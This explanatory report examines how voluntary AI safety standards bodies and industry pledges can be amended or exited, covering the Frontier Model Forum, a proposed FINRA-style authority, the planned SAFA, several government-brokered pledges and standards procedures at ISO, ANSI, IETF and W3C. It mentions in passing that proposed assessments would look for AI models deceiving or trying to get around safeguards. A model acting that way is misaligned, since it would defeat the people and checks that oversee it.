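# Amendment and exit rules for voluntary AI safety standards bodies

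## Voluntary AI safety standards bodies and the rules that govern them

A voluntary AI safety standards body is an organisation through which AI companies write and maintain shared safety rules, though no law requires them to join. Its members are usually frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some bodies only publish technical documents. Others are self-regulatory organisations, which an industry runs or funds and which set and enforce rules for their members, sometimes under a government agency.

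The founders of such a body have to make two related decisions: who may change the rules, and who may leave when the rules change. If a majority can rewrite the rules at will, a company may be bound by rules it never accepted, so it will want a way out before it joins. If every member holds a veto, the rules may fall behind the technology. If members can leave without consequence, any large member can threaten to go whenever it dislikes a proposal, which gives it an informal veto under any voting rule.

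A body's charter is its founding rules (its articles, bylaws or statutes), which set who votes, how rules change and how members leave. An amendment is a formal change to a charter, a standard or an agreement. Some charters require a supermajority for amendments, meaning a share of the vote above one half, such as two thirds or three quarters. In a body of six members with a two-thirds rule, four votes carry an amendment, so any three members who vote together form a blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop a proposal. Standards organisations often work instead by consensus, which they define as broad agreement after the participants have considered objections. This agreement need not be unanimous.

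An outvoted member may have an opt-out, a right to stay in the body without accepting a particular rule or change. Otherwise it can leave. Resignation ends a company's membership of a body and is distinct from withdrawal, which ends its obligations under a binding agreement on the terms that the agreement or the law allows. Either may involve a notice period before it takes effect, and a survival clause may keep some obligations, such as confidentiality, in force afterwards.

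### Four layers of rules

When AI companies speak of their shared safety rules, they may mean any of four kinds of document, each of which can have its own amendment and exit procedures.

The charter is the most basic of the rules that govern a standards body. The main existing example of such a body in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In its founding statement, *Our purpose*, the four companies committed to setting up "a charter, governance and funding", with a working group and an executive board to lead the effort. A change to the charter alters who holds power in the body, and a member that cannot accept the change would ordinarily resign.

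The next category is the technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish jointly. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the first contains requirements for AI management systems and the second offers guidance on AI risk management. An outside assessor can check a company's claim that it conforms to requirements, but has much less to check when the standard only offers guidance. Technical committees revise these texts on their own schedule, and a company that dislikes a new edition can stop claiming conformity without having to resign from any organization.

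A third layer consists of agreements that companies sign separately from their membership. In March 2025, for example, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed one on sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The parties amend or leave such an agreement under its own terms.

Finally, a company may publish its own safety policy. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which combines automated tests with expert reviews. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that much of the testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that develop them. A company can rewrite its own policy without anyone else's vote, unless it has promised otherwise. These policies cover much of the same subject matter as formal standards. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety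 Frameworks and Standards*, compared companies' frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and found that they converge on some points and diverge on others. Two similarly worded commitments can therefore differ greatly in how easily a company can drop them.

A developer that resigns from the Forum stops paying fees and gives up its seat on the board. Its duties under the information-sharing agreement may continue, depending on the agreement's terms. Any certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own safety policy would be unaffected, unless the terms of one document depend on another.

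The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires member firms to publicly disclose their guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of frontier models, and to show that their review processes may delay or suspend a model's deployment. Each member writes its own guidelines, and the disclosure criterion sets no minimum content, so a member could loosen its guidelines considerably and still meet the criterion.

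### The Frontier Model Forum and the formal standards organisations

The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations. According to its *Our mission*, members' fees fund it, an operating board of members' representatives oversees it, and it does not lobby. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). These figures exclude a $12 million research fund to which philanthropic donors also contributed.

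The Forum's mandate is to identify best practices, support the development of standards, advance research and help companies and governments share information. So far it has mostly published issue briefs and technical reports, on subjects such as when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Several of the briefs have "preliminary" in their titles. Documents like these are easy to amend, partly because the Forum claims no power to penalise a member that ignores them. A body that enforced its standards would find every revision much harder to agree on.

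Admission is more demanding. An applicant must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, show a track record on safety, and commit to funding the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. This threshold rises as better models reach the 12-month mark, so a developer that stopped improving its models would eventually fall below it even if the definition stayed the same. The published criteria do not cover what happens to a member in that position, or to one that wants to leave before its three-year funding commitment ends.

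The Frontier Model Forum's membership page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders. Its annual report lists one board member from each of the six companies.

Formal standards organisations such as ISO work differently. ISO's members are national standards bodies, so an AI company takes part through its own country's committees and has no ISO membership to resign. Other organisations build on the published standards. allAfrica describes a centre, a venture of the Eswatini Standards Authority and the company AICE Africa, that plans to draw on both of the AI standards above when it assesses systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria for assessors. When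 a committee amends a standard, everyone who has built on it must decide whether to adopt the change.

### The Hassabis proposal

The most discussed design for a stronger body comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Unlike the members of a voluntary body, those firms generally have to join. Industry would provide most of the new body's funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and Hassabis told Axios that he envisaged an independent majority (*Google DeepMind's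 Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether it is open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. The assessments would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk domains, as well as signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the assessments had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US market. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) gives the review period as at least 30 days, but the essay proposing the body makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could comply with a shorter review.

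Hassabis would have the body update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and replace benchmarks that models have outgrown. It would also revise the threshold, and each revision could bring in companies that had no part in writing the rules. The regime could also become stricter, up to coordinating a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories. A company might care little about a new quarterly test but a great deal about a vote to slow its research, yet the essay proposes no voting rule for either. Hassabis also does not specify who would judge whether the assessments had proved effective, or what a developer could do if it disagreed.

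The move from a voluntary to a mandatory system matters most for exit. During the voluntary phase, a developer that objects to a new test can decline to hand over its model, but if it refused afterwards, it would lose access to the American market. A company deciding whether to join early would want to know how and when the system will become mandatory, and so would people who doubt that it ever will. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

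The independent majority has also drawn scrutiny because it would determine whether the industry could outvote everyone else on an amendment. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry ones. They add that concerns persist about "composition drift", in which shifting conflicts of interest among the public representatives gradually pull a board away from public priorities. A seat count in a charter is therefore only a partial safeguard, and rules on who qualifies as independent probably matter as much.

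### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis had asked for a federal initiative. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report, published three days after the essay, that the White House was reviewing a proposal modelled on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Kahn adds that the SEC would have overseen the new body. A draft executive order then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to insufficient support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, points to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, and reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. Both explanations may be true, and both writers were summarising the same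 report.

That report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026), cited anonymous people familiar with the matter. It described a plan by the three companies to create a standards body without government oversight and launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan notes that her publication had not independently verified these details. The project's existence is better supported, because OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

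李 gives the fullest list of planned functions. SAFA would:

- support third-party testing of models before deployment;
- write norms for reporting safety and security incidents;
- work out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made voluntarily;
- set up a system for accrediting independent auditors.

The third of these would move text from one layer to another. A company can revise on its own a promise in its own policy. Once SAFA had turned that promise into a shared standard, a member that wanted to soften it would have to get others to agree, use an opt-out, or leave.

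As of the September reports, the working group had also not settled the terms of membership, whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that already does some of this testing. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to fall within the first round, though their models might qualify later. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. As a voluntary body, SAFA would have no authority over Meta if it stayed out.

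Enforcement is just as unclear. 李 describes the aim as a mechanism with more executive force than the Forum, but Stan found that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Some critics object to the project itself. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and who can take part. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create such organisations mainly to answer public concern.

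As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch or published a charter for it. (The White House accord, whose signatories met officials on 3 December according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, is a separate set of pledges.) SAFA's founders can still write rules for amendment and exit before any member has an interest in a particular dispute. Writing in July about the federal version, Nguyen and colleagues recommended that the charter require the body to revise its measurement methods regularly as the science matures. They also recommended that any agreement combine multiyear funding from a company with access to its models, including those not yet deployed, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either one. Under the arrangements they described, companies decided release by release whether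 to give evaluators access, and could end their cooperation by not offering the next model.

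## Pledges made without a rule for changing or leaving them

Frontier developers have made many of their shared safety promises outside any standards body, in pledges that governments arranged and announced. The main ones are the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and the White House accord and the Paris call, both from the autumn of 2026. All are voluntary, and no published account of any of them mentions a rule for leaving. Signatories don't need one to leave, because they have no legal obligation to stay. But a formal exit gives everyone else a dated public record of the decision, whereas a company can otherwise stop keeping its promise without telling anyone.

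### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration. The promises include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protecting the weights of unreleased models, and reporting publicly on what each significant new model can and cannot do.

In the one sentence on duration, the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". It does not specify whose regulations, so a company might claim that a Californian or European law had released it, and nobody was responsible for deciding whether that was right. Companies may add commitments of their own, but the text has no provision for dropping one. Promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the company's "current most advanced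 model". A cheaper model slightly less powerful than the company's best would therefore fall outside several of the promises without any change to the text.

For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the November 2024 election whether they would keep to the pledge under President Trump. Inflection AI said that its commitments remained, Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and only some of the 16 gave an explicit yes. Nothing in the text tied the promises to Biden's presidency, and Congress had passed no law that would have replaced them, so they still applied on their own terms. The companies that declined to comment had neither left nor confirmed that they were staying. Their conduct would not have settled the matter, since it was unclear, as FedScoop noted, whether companies had done the promised work because of the pledge.

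### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the next pledge, signed by 16 companies and other organisations, at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, has no end date or exit clause. It does have something close to an amendment rule. Because the science is still developing, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", and a signatory that changes its approach must explain why in a public update.

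How far signatories may change their approaches depends on what counts as an approach. The text sets three broad outcomes (effective risk management, accountability and transparency) and describes the approaches to them in eight numbered paragraphs. In the fourth, which is the most demanding, signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risks below thresholds set in advance. Read literally, the permission to evolve covers this promise too, so a company could drop it, publish its reasons and remain a signatory in good standing. On a stricter reading, the only stated ground for changing course is "the evolving state of the science", which does not include pressure from a competitor. The stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the text, but no one has the authority to enforce it.

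The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20 signatories, but METR counted only twelve companies with published policies. By that count, at least eight signatories were about ten months late. The commitments set no consequence for missing the deadline, and an outsider cannot tell whether a signatory is late or has given up on publishing.

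The Seoul text also shows that when pledges have no amendment procedure, they change because somebody writes a new one. It repeats the eight White House promises in one long sentence, as "current best practices", and loosens some of them. In 2023 the companies promised red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, but in the Seoul text the promise is red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". The Seoul text keeps the promise of research on societal risks but drops the references to bias, discrimination and privacy. It contains no statement that it replaces the older pledge, so a company that signed both can cite whichever version of a promise suits it.

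### The Paris call of November 2026

The Paris call for AI safety and security (9 November 2026) has a more mixed group of signatories. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), executives of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. Japan and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting but are not on that list. According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

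The commitments cover many of the same topics as the earlier pledges, with some additions. Developers promised to make their models available to qualified independent evaluators and to set up mechanisms for shutting their systems down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats, in a common public repository. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

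Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither an implementation timetable nor a sanctions regime in the French presidency's communiqué. New signatories can still join the call, and the Canadian prime minister's office expects to update it as they do, but no account mentions a rule for removing a name. Changing the commitments themselves would also be awkward, because the three kinds of signatory promised different things. If the developers wanted to disclose less, it is unclear whether the governments would have to agree, or whether Norway's consent would count as much as Synthesia's.

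### The White House accord and its December milestones

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, empower an internal team to check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

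The 2023 commitments were supposed to end when regulation arrived, but a new statute would not release the accord's signatories. They said it might make sense to turn the steps into law, but that they were committed "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Neither that article nor Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports an end date or a procedure for changing the text. The nearest equivalent is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but there is no stated rule on whether a majority can adopt a standard over one company's objection. Business Standard also reports that the accord creates no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can choose its own and presumably change them later.

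On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, and the White House then issued a statement that included dates. CNA reported the main points, and the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted one passage at greater length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Deadline | Step | Verb in the reports |
|---|---|---|
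| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim to" |

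The verbs differ in strength, and the weakest is used for the board review, the only step that would have directors ask whether the company is keeping its commitments. A plan for technical controls is due in December, but the controls themselves have no date yet.

The December statement is hard to call an amendment. The President and the companies' leaders signed the accord, whereas officials and company representatives attended the December meeting, which published only a White House statement, with no revised text for anyone to sign. Part of the statement is better described as interpretation, because the accord already called for an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, and adding a date only settles when they are due. Other parts look like new promises. The accord, as quoted, did not require companies to announce a roadmap, and it gave the board committee the job of overseeing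 controls, which is narrower than reviewing compliance with the whole accord.

The statement names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It probably doesn't legally bind any of them, since the accord is voluntary and a later statement about how to carry it out can hardly be more binding. It is also the government's account of what the companies agreed to, so a company that missed a date could say that its representative had accepted a looser commitment, and there is no signed document to check this against. It is unclear whether a developer that joined the accord next year would take on the December dates or only the September text. The companies could clear up much of this by publishing the milestones under their own names, but that would expose them to more legal risk.

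### Policies that a company can change alone

A company's own safety policy has the opposite problem, because the procedure for changing it is usually clear and the company controls every step. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Eight also set conditions for halting development of a model, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Companies can generally change these conditions by updating the policy.

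Anthropic used that power in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its pledge to pause if it could not put required safeguards in place in time. The policy had required safeguards for each "capability threshold", such as giving significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological weapon. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it held a significant lead over its competitors, but it no longer promised to stop while others caught up or pulled ahead. It replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

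Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. It argued that if a careful developer stops and others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the original promise. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read a draft of the new version and told *TIME* that he found the change understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

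OpenAI had dealt with the same problem by writing an exception in advance. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, its own strict safeguards prevent less harm than before.

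Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told *Fortune* that the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were fixed, and warned of a race to the bottom. The last condition is meant to prevent such a race but only partly does, because a developer that stays just above its least careful competitor will lower its safeguards whenever that competitor does. If several developers adopted the same clause, a single reckless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards while remaining in compliance.

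Anthropic's earlier policy had a provision similar to OpenAI's. A footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 made competitors central to the policy. Both companies judge their own compliance, but OpenAI's exception is easier for outsiders to check because it required a specific event and a public acknowledgement. Anthropic's judgement of whether it holds a significant lead is much more a matter of opinion.

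The change also tests the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. On the stricter reading, those reasons would not qualify because they largely concerned competitors.

### When a dropped pledge may count as deception

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences if customers rely on it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this section. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

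The case is strongest when a company breaks a promise it still publishes. The FTC has brought many such actions over privacy policies, including ones that no law required. By analogy, a developer that advertised independent testing of every model before release, and then released one untested, would be vulnerable to a similar action. A developer that openly withdraws the promise first is much safer, because its statements about current practice remain true. Anthropic's published revision falls into this category, at least for future conduct.

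A company that quietly drops a pledge but leaves it in its sales material is still making the old claim. One that silently edits its website is harder to pursue. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme and had promised not to share customers' personal information. The company had revised its privacy policy to allow sharing, and the FTC objected to it applying the new terms to information collected under the old ones. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies against quietly making similar changes to their terms. Safety pledges differ, though, because Gateway's customers had handed over their data in reliance on its promise, while most chatbot users have given up nothing comparable in return for a policy on catastrophic risk.

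A complaint would also have to show that the promise was specific enough to mislead. A promise of "robust internal controls" could mean almost anything, whereas a promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December can be checked. It may be harder to show that the promise was material. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, but a developer would reply that people choose an AI model for its price and quality and have never read its risk thresholds. Business customers who ask about safety before they buy would make better witnesses. The developer would add that its policy openly reserved the right to change. That is a reasonable defence of a published revision, but not of ignoring the version in force.

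Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order that typically lasts 20 years and carries penalties for later violations. A successful case could therefore turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. Private plaintiffs have to rely on state law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the Supreme Court of California held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could be commercial speech, subject to the state's consumer protection laws, even though many appeared in press releases and letters. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

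In 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. The statute also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation without having to show that any consumer relied on the promise.

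## The steps of amending a standard

A frontier developer can rewrite its own safety policy in a day, but a standards committee may need a year or more to change a standard because it has to give outsiders notice and answer their objections. One such process is now under way for frontier AI. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit that accredits the organisations that write American standards, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help draft a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that an accredited developer called INCITS (the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards) runs the work as project INCITS 594202x. The framework will be a new standard, but ANSI requires almost the same steps to amend one.

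### Proposal and notice

INCITS has to notify ANSI when it starts a project, and ANSI announces the project in its bulletin, *Standards Action*. Under the rules of ANSI (2025), outsiders then have 30 days to comment. Most comments can't delay the project much, since the developer, here INCITS, only has to reply in writing. But if a commenter claims that the project duplicates or conflicts with another American National Standard, the developer and the commenter have 90 days to hold a meeting of the affected groups. The developer then has another 30 days to report the outcome, and it cannot release a draft for public review until it does. An opponent could therefore hold back the draft for about five months after the announcement, although the committee could keep writing in the meantime. The meeting's outcome does not bind the developer. If the meeting never happens despite the developer's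 genuine efforts to arrange it, the developer may proceed without it.

ISO makes it easier to start an amendment than a new standard. Starting a new standard requires a 12-week ballot of the national bodies, which the committee's chair can shorten to eight weeks. Starting an amendment requires only a decision by the committee responsible for the text, which it can make at any time. These rules come from a single procedure that ISO and IEC now share (ISO/IEC, 2026). The procedure came into force on 5 October 2026, according to an ISO circular (ISO, 2026).

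When a standard is being amended, ISO and IEC also limit comments to the part being changed. This matters in AI committees because their membership changes often. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and some complained that newcomers reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed. The limit makes it harder for newcomers to reopen provisions that have already been published.

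The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, has no formal membership. Anyone can propose a change by posting a draft and arguing for it on a mailing list. The IETF does not alter the content of a published standard, so each change becomes a new document that updates or replaces the old one. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, member organisations review a working group's charter before the group begins. A member that opposes a whole line of work can therefore object before drafting starts.

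### Public comment and ballots

Once INCITS has a draft, ANSI opens it to public comment for 30, 45 or 60 days, depending on its length and how easily people can obtain it. INCITS must try to resolve every objection that relates to the draft, and must tell each objector in writing what it decided and why. It reports unresolved objections to the voting committee, whose members can then change their votes. If INCITS makes a substantive change to satisfy an objector, it has to put that change out for public comment too, so accepting an objection can take longer than rejecting it.

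These duties protect small participants, but large ones can use them more. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, note that large companies often employ specialists who respond to every proposal and submit many of their own. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. The interviewees also described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely absent from formal standards work, so the companies most practiced at obstructing standards may not be the ones that build the most capable models.

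ISO's members vote as countries, and an amendment passes through the following stages.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed | How opponents can slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to amend | The committee | At any time | Argue that the change expands the standard's scope, which would require a larger majority |
| Committee draft | National bodies on the committee comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Two of them can force a meeting if they dislike the plan for dealing with comments |
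| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Vote no and give technical reasons, or, with one other committee member, force a meeting over the chair's next step |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | Vote no and give technical reasons |
| Publication | The chief executive's office | Within 6 weeks | Have an appeal pending |

An amendment with wide support can take less time than the table shows. The chair may skip the committee draft, and a text that passes the enquiry vote without technical changes goes straight to publication. The formal steps after drafting could then take as little as 18 weeks.

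For a contested amendment, the overall deadline matters more. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached its final ballot within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. This single limit replaced the separate tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months that Roberts and Ziosi reported. A deadline puts pressure on a slow committee, but it also lets opponents defeat an amendment by delaying it long enough.

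### Rough consensus and formal objections

Before a draft goes to a ballot at ISO, the committee's chair must judge whether there is consensus, meaning that no important part of the affected interests still opposes the draft on a substantial issue. If there is such opposition, the chair must try in good faith to resolve it. But under the procedure, sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto", and the chair can record it and carry on. The opponents can then only vote against the draft or appeal.

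The IETF relies even more heavily on judgement, through what it calls rough consensus. A working group's chair asks whether the group has properly considered each objection, rather than how many people hold it. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that one person who points out a real technical flaw can prevent rough consensus until the group has dealt with it, however many people support the draft. A draft can also go ahead despite many objectors if they have no unanswered technical argument. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for or against a proposal, to get a sense of the room without counting. Anyone can join the IETF, so a company could win a count by sending more employees.

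Rough consensus would suit some questions about frontier AI better than others. Engineers can often settle whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. But whether a given chance of helping someone build a biological weapon is acceptable depends partly on values, and a chair who ruled that the objections had been answered would be choosing between those values. The IETF also has a check on its working groups. After a group finishes a draft, the whole IETF has at least two weeks to comment, and then a steering group of senior engineers reviews it. Any member of the steering group can hold up a draft until its authors deal with a stated problem. The other members can override the hold but rarely do, so each member has something close to a veto even though the IETF avoids voting.

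At the W3C, anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal objection with reasons. Staff look for a compromise. If that fails, a council drawn mainly from two of the W3C's standing boards upholds or overrules the objection, a decision the W3C's director used to make. In 2021 Google, Apple and Mozilla, three of the most important browser makers, objected to a standard for decentralised identifiers, which let people prove who they are online without relying on a central registry. The director overruled them in June 2022, and the W3C published the standard in July, nearly a year after it had put the text forward for final review. The objections delayed the standard but did not stop it. The companies could still choose not to build it into their browsers, and a frontier developer that lost a similar argument in a voluntary body could likewise decline to apply the result.

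### Appeals, publication and date of effect

An appeal over the INCITS framework would go first to INCITS and only then, in most cases, to ANSI. The appellant has to show that a procedural failure has harmed or will harm it. INCITS must finish hearing such appeals before it asks ANSI to approve the text, so even a weak appeal causes some delay.

During an appeal, ISO and IEC continue drafting and voting through the final ballot, but they can't publish the standard until the appeal is resolved. Only a national body on the committee can appeal against a draft, and the appeal must raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation. An AI company would therefore have to persuade its country's standards body to appeal on its behalf. The IETF lets individuals appeal within two months of a decision, starting with the working group's chair and moving up through the steering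 group to a separate architecture board.

After a voluntary standard is amended, nobody has to follow the new version by a given date unless a contract, a certification scheme or a law sets one. When ISO and IEC revised their information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, the bodies that oversee certifiers gave certified companies three years to move to the new edition. Three years would be far too long for a frontier AI test, since several generations of models would appear in that time. But a rule with immediate effect would apply to models that had almost completed their testing under the old one. A standards body could avoid most of this problem by applying each new test to models whose final evaluation begins after a fixed date.

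### Faster routes

None of the ordinary procedures above is fast enough for the quarterly benchmark updates that Hassabis suggested, since ISO's 12-week enquiry vote alone takes almost a whole quarter. Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards adapt faster than government regulation, whose mandatory steps can take years. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal standards bodies are too slow to write detailed rules for the most advanced AI. Both claims can be true, because Mueller and Yoo compare standards with legislation and rulemaking, while Roberts and Ziosi compare them with the technology.

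A committee can save the most time by delegating. For a standard that needs frequent changes, ISO and IEC can appoint a maintenance agency, a small group with authority to update specified parts of the text. ISO's country codes are updated this way, and South Sudan had its code the month after it became independent in July 2011. The IETF similarly lets a named expert approve new entries in some technical registries without a new standard. A frontier AI standard could require developers to run every test on a current list and let specialists maintain the list. Roberts and Ziosi recommend a similar division of labour, in which formal bodies write the general requirements and more agile groups, such as the industry consortium MLCommons, supply detailed specifications.

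However, the specialists would have a great deal of power. If a standard requires a model to pass "the current tests", whoever chooses the tests and the pass marks decides how safe the model has to be. Country codes are a poor guide here, since few companies lose money when a new country gets a code. It would be safer to let the specialists replace questions that models have learned or that have become too easy, while the full committee decides which danger the test should detect and how much risk to accept.

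When a committee cannot wait for a full standard, ISO and IEC let it publish a Publicly Available Specification after an eight-week ballot with a lower voting threshold. The specification expires after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such routes involve less rigorous scrutiny, which makes capture by companies easier. A closer model for emergencies is the US National Fire Protection Association's "tentative interim amendment", which it can issue between editions of a fire code. The amendment automatically becomes a proposal for the next edition and then goes through the full procedure.

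For frontier AI, six years is much too long for a provisional rule. A limit of six months or a year would give the committee time to study a newly discovered danger without letting a hurried rule become permanent by neglect. But under a sunset clause, a rule lapses unless the members renew it, so opponents only have to prevent agreement until the deadline. The charter could reduce this risk by requiring a renewal vote before the rule expires, and it should state whether the previous rule returns if the vote fails.

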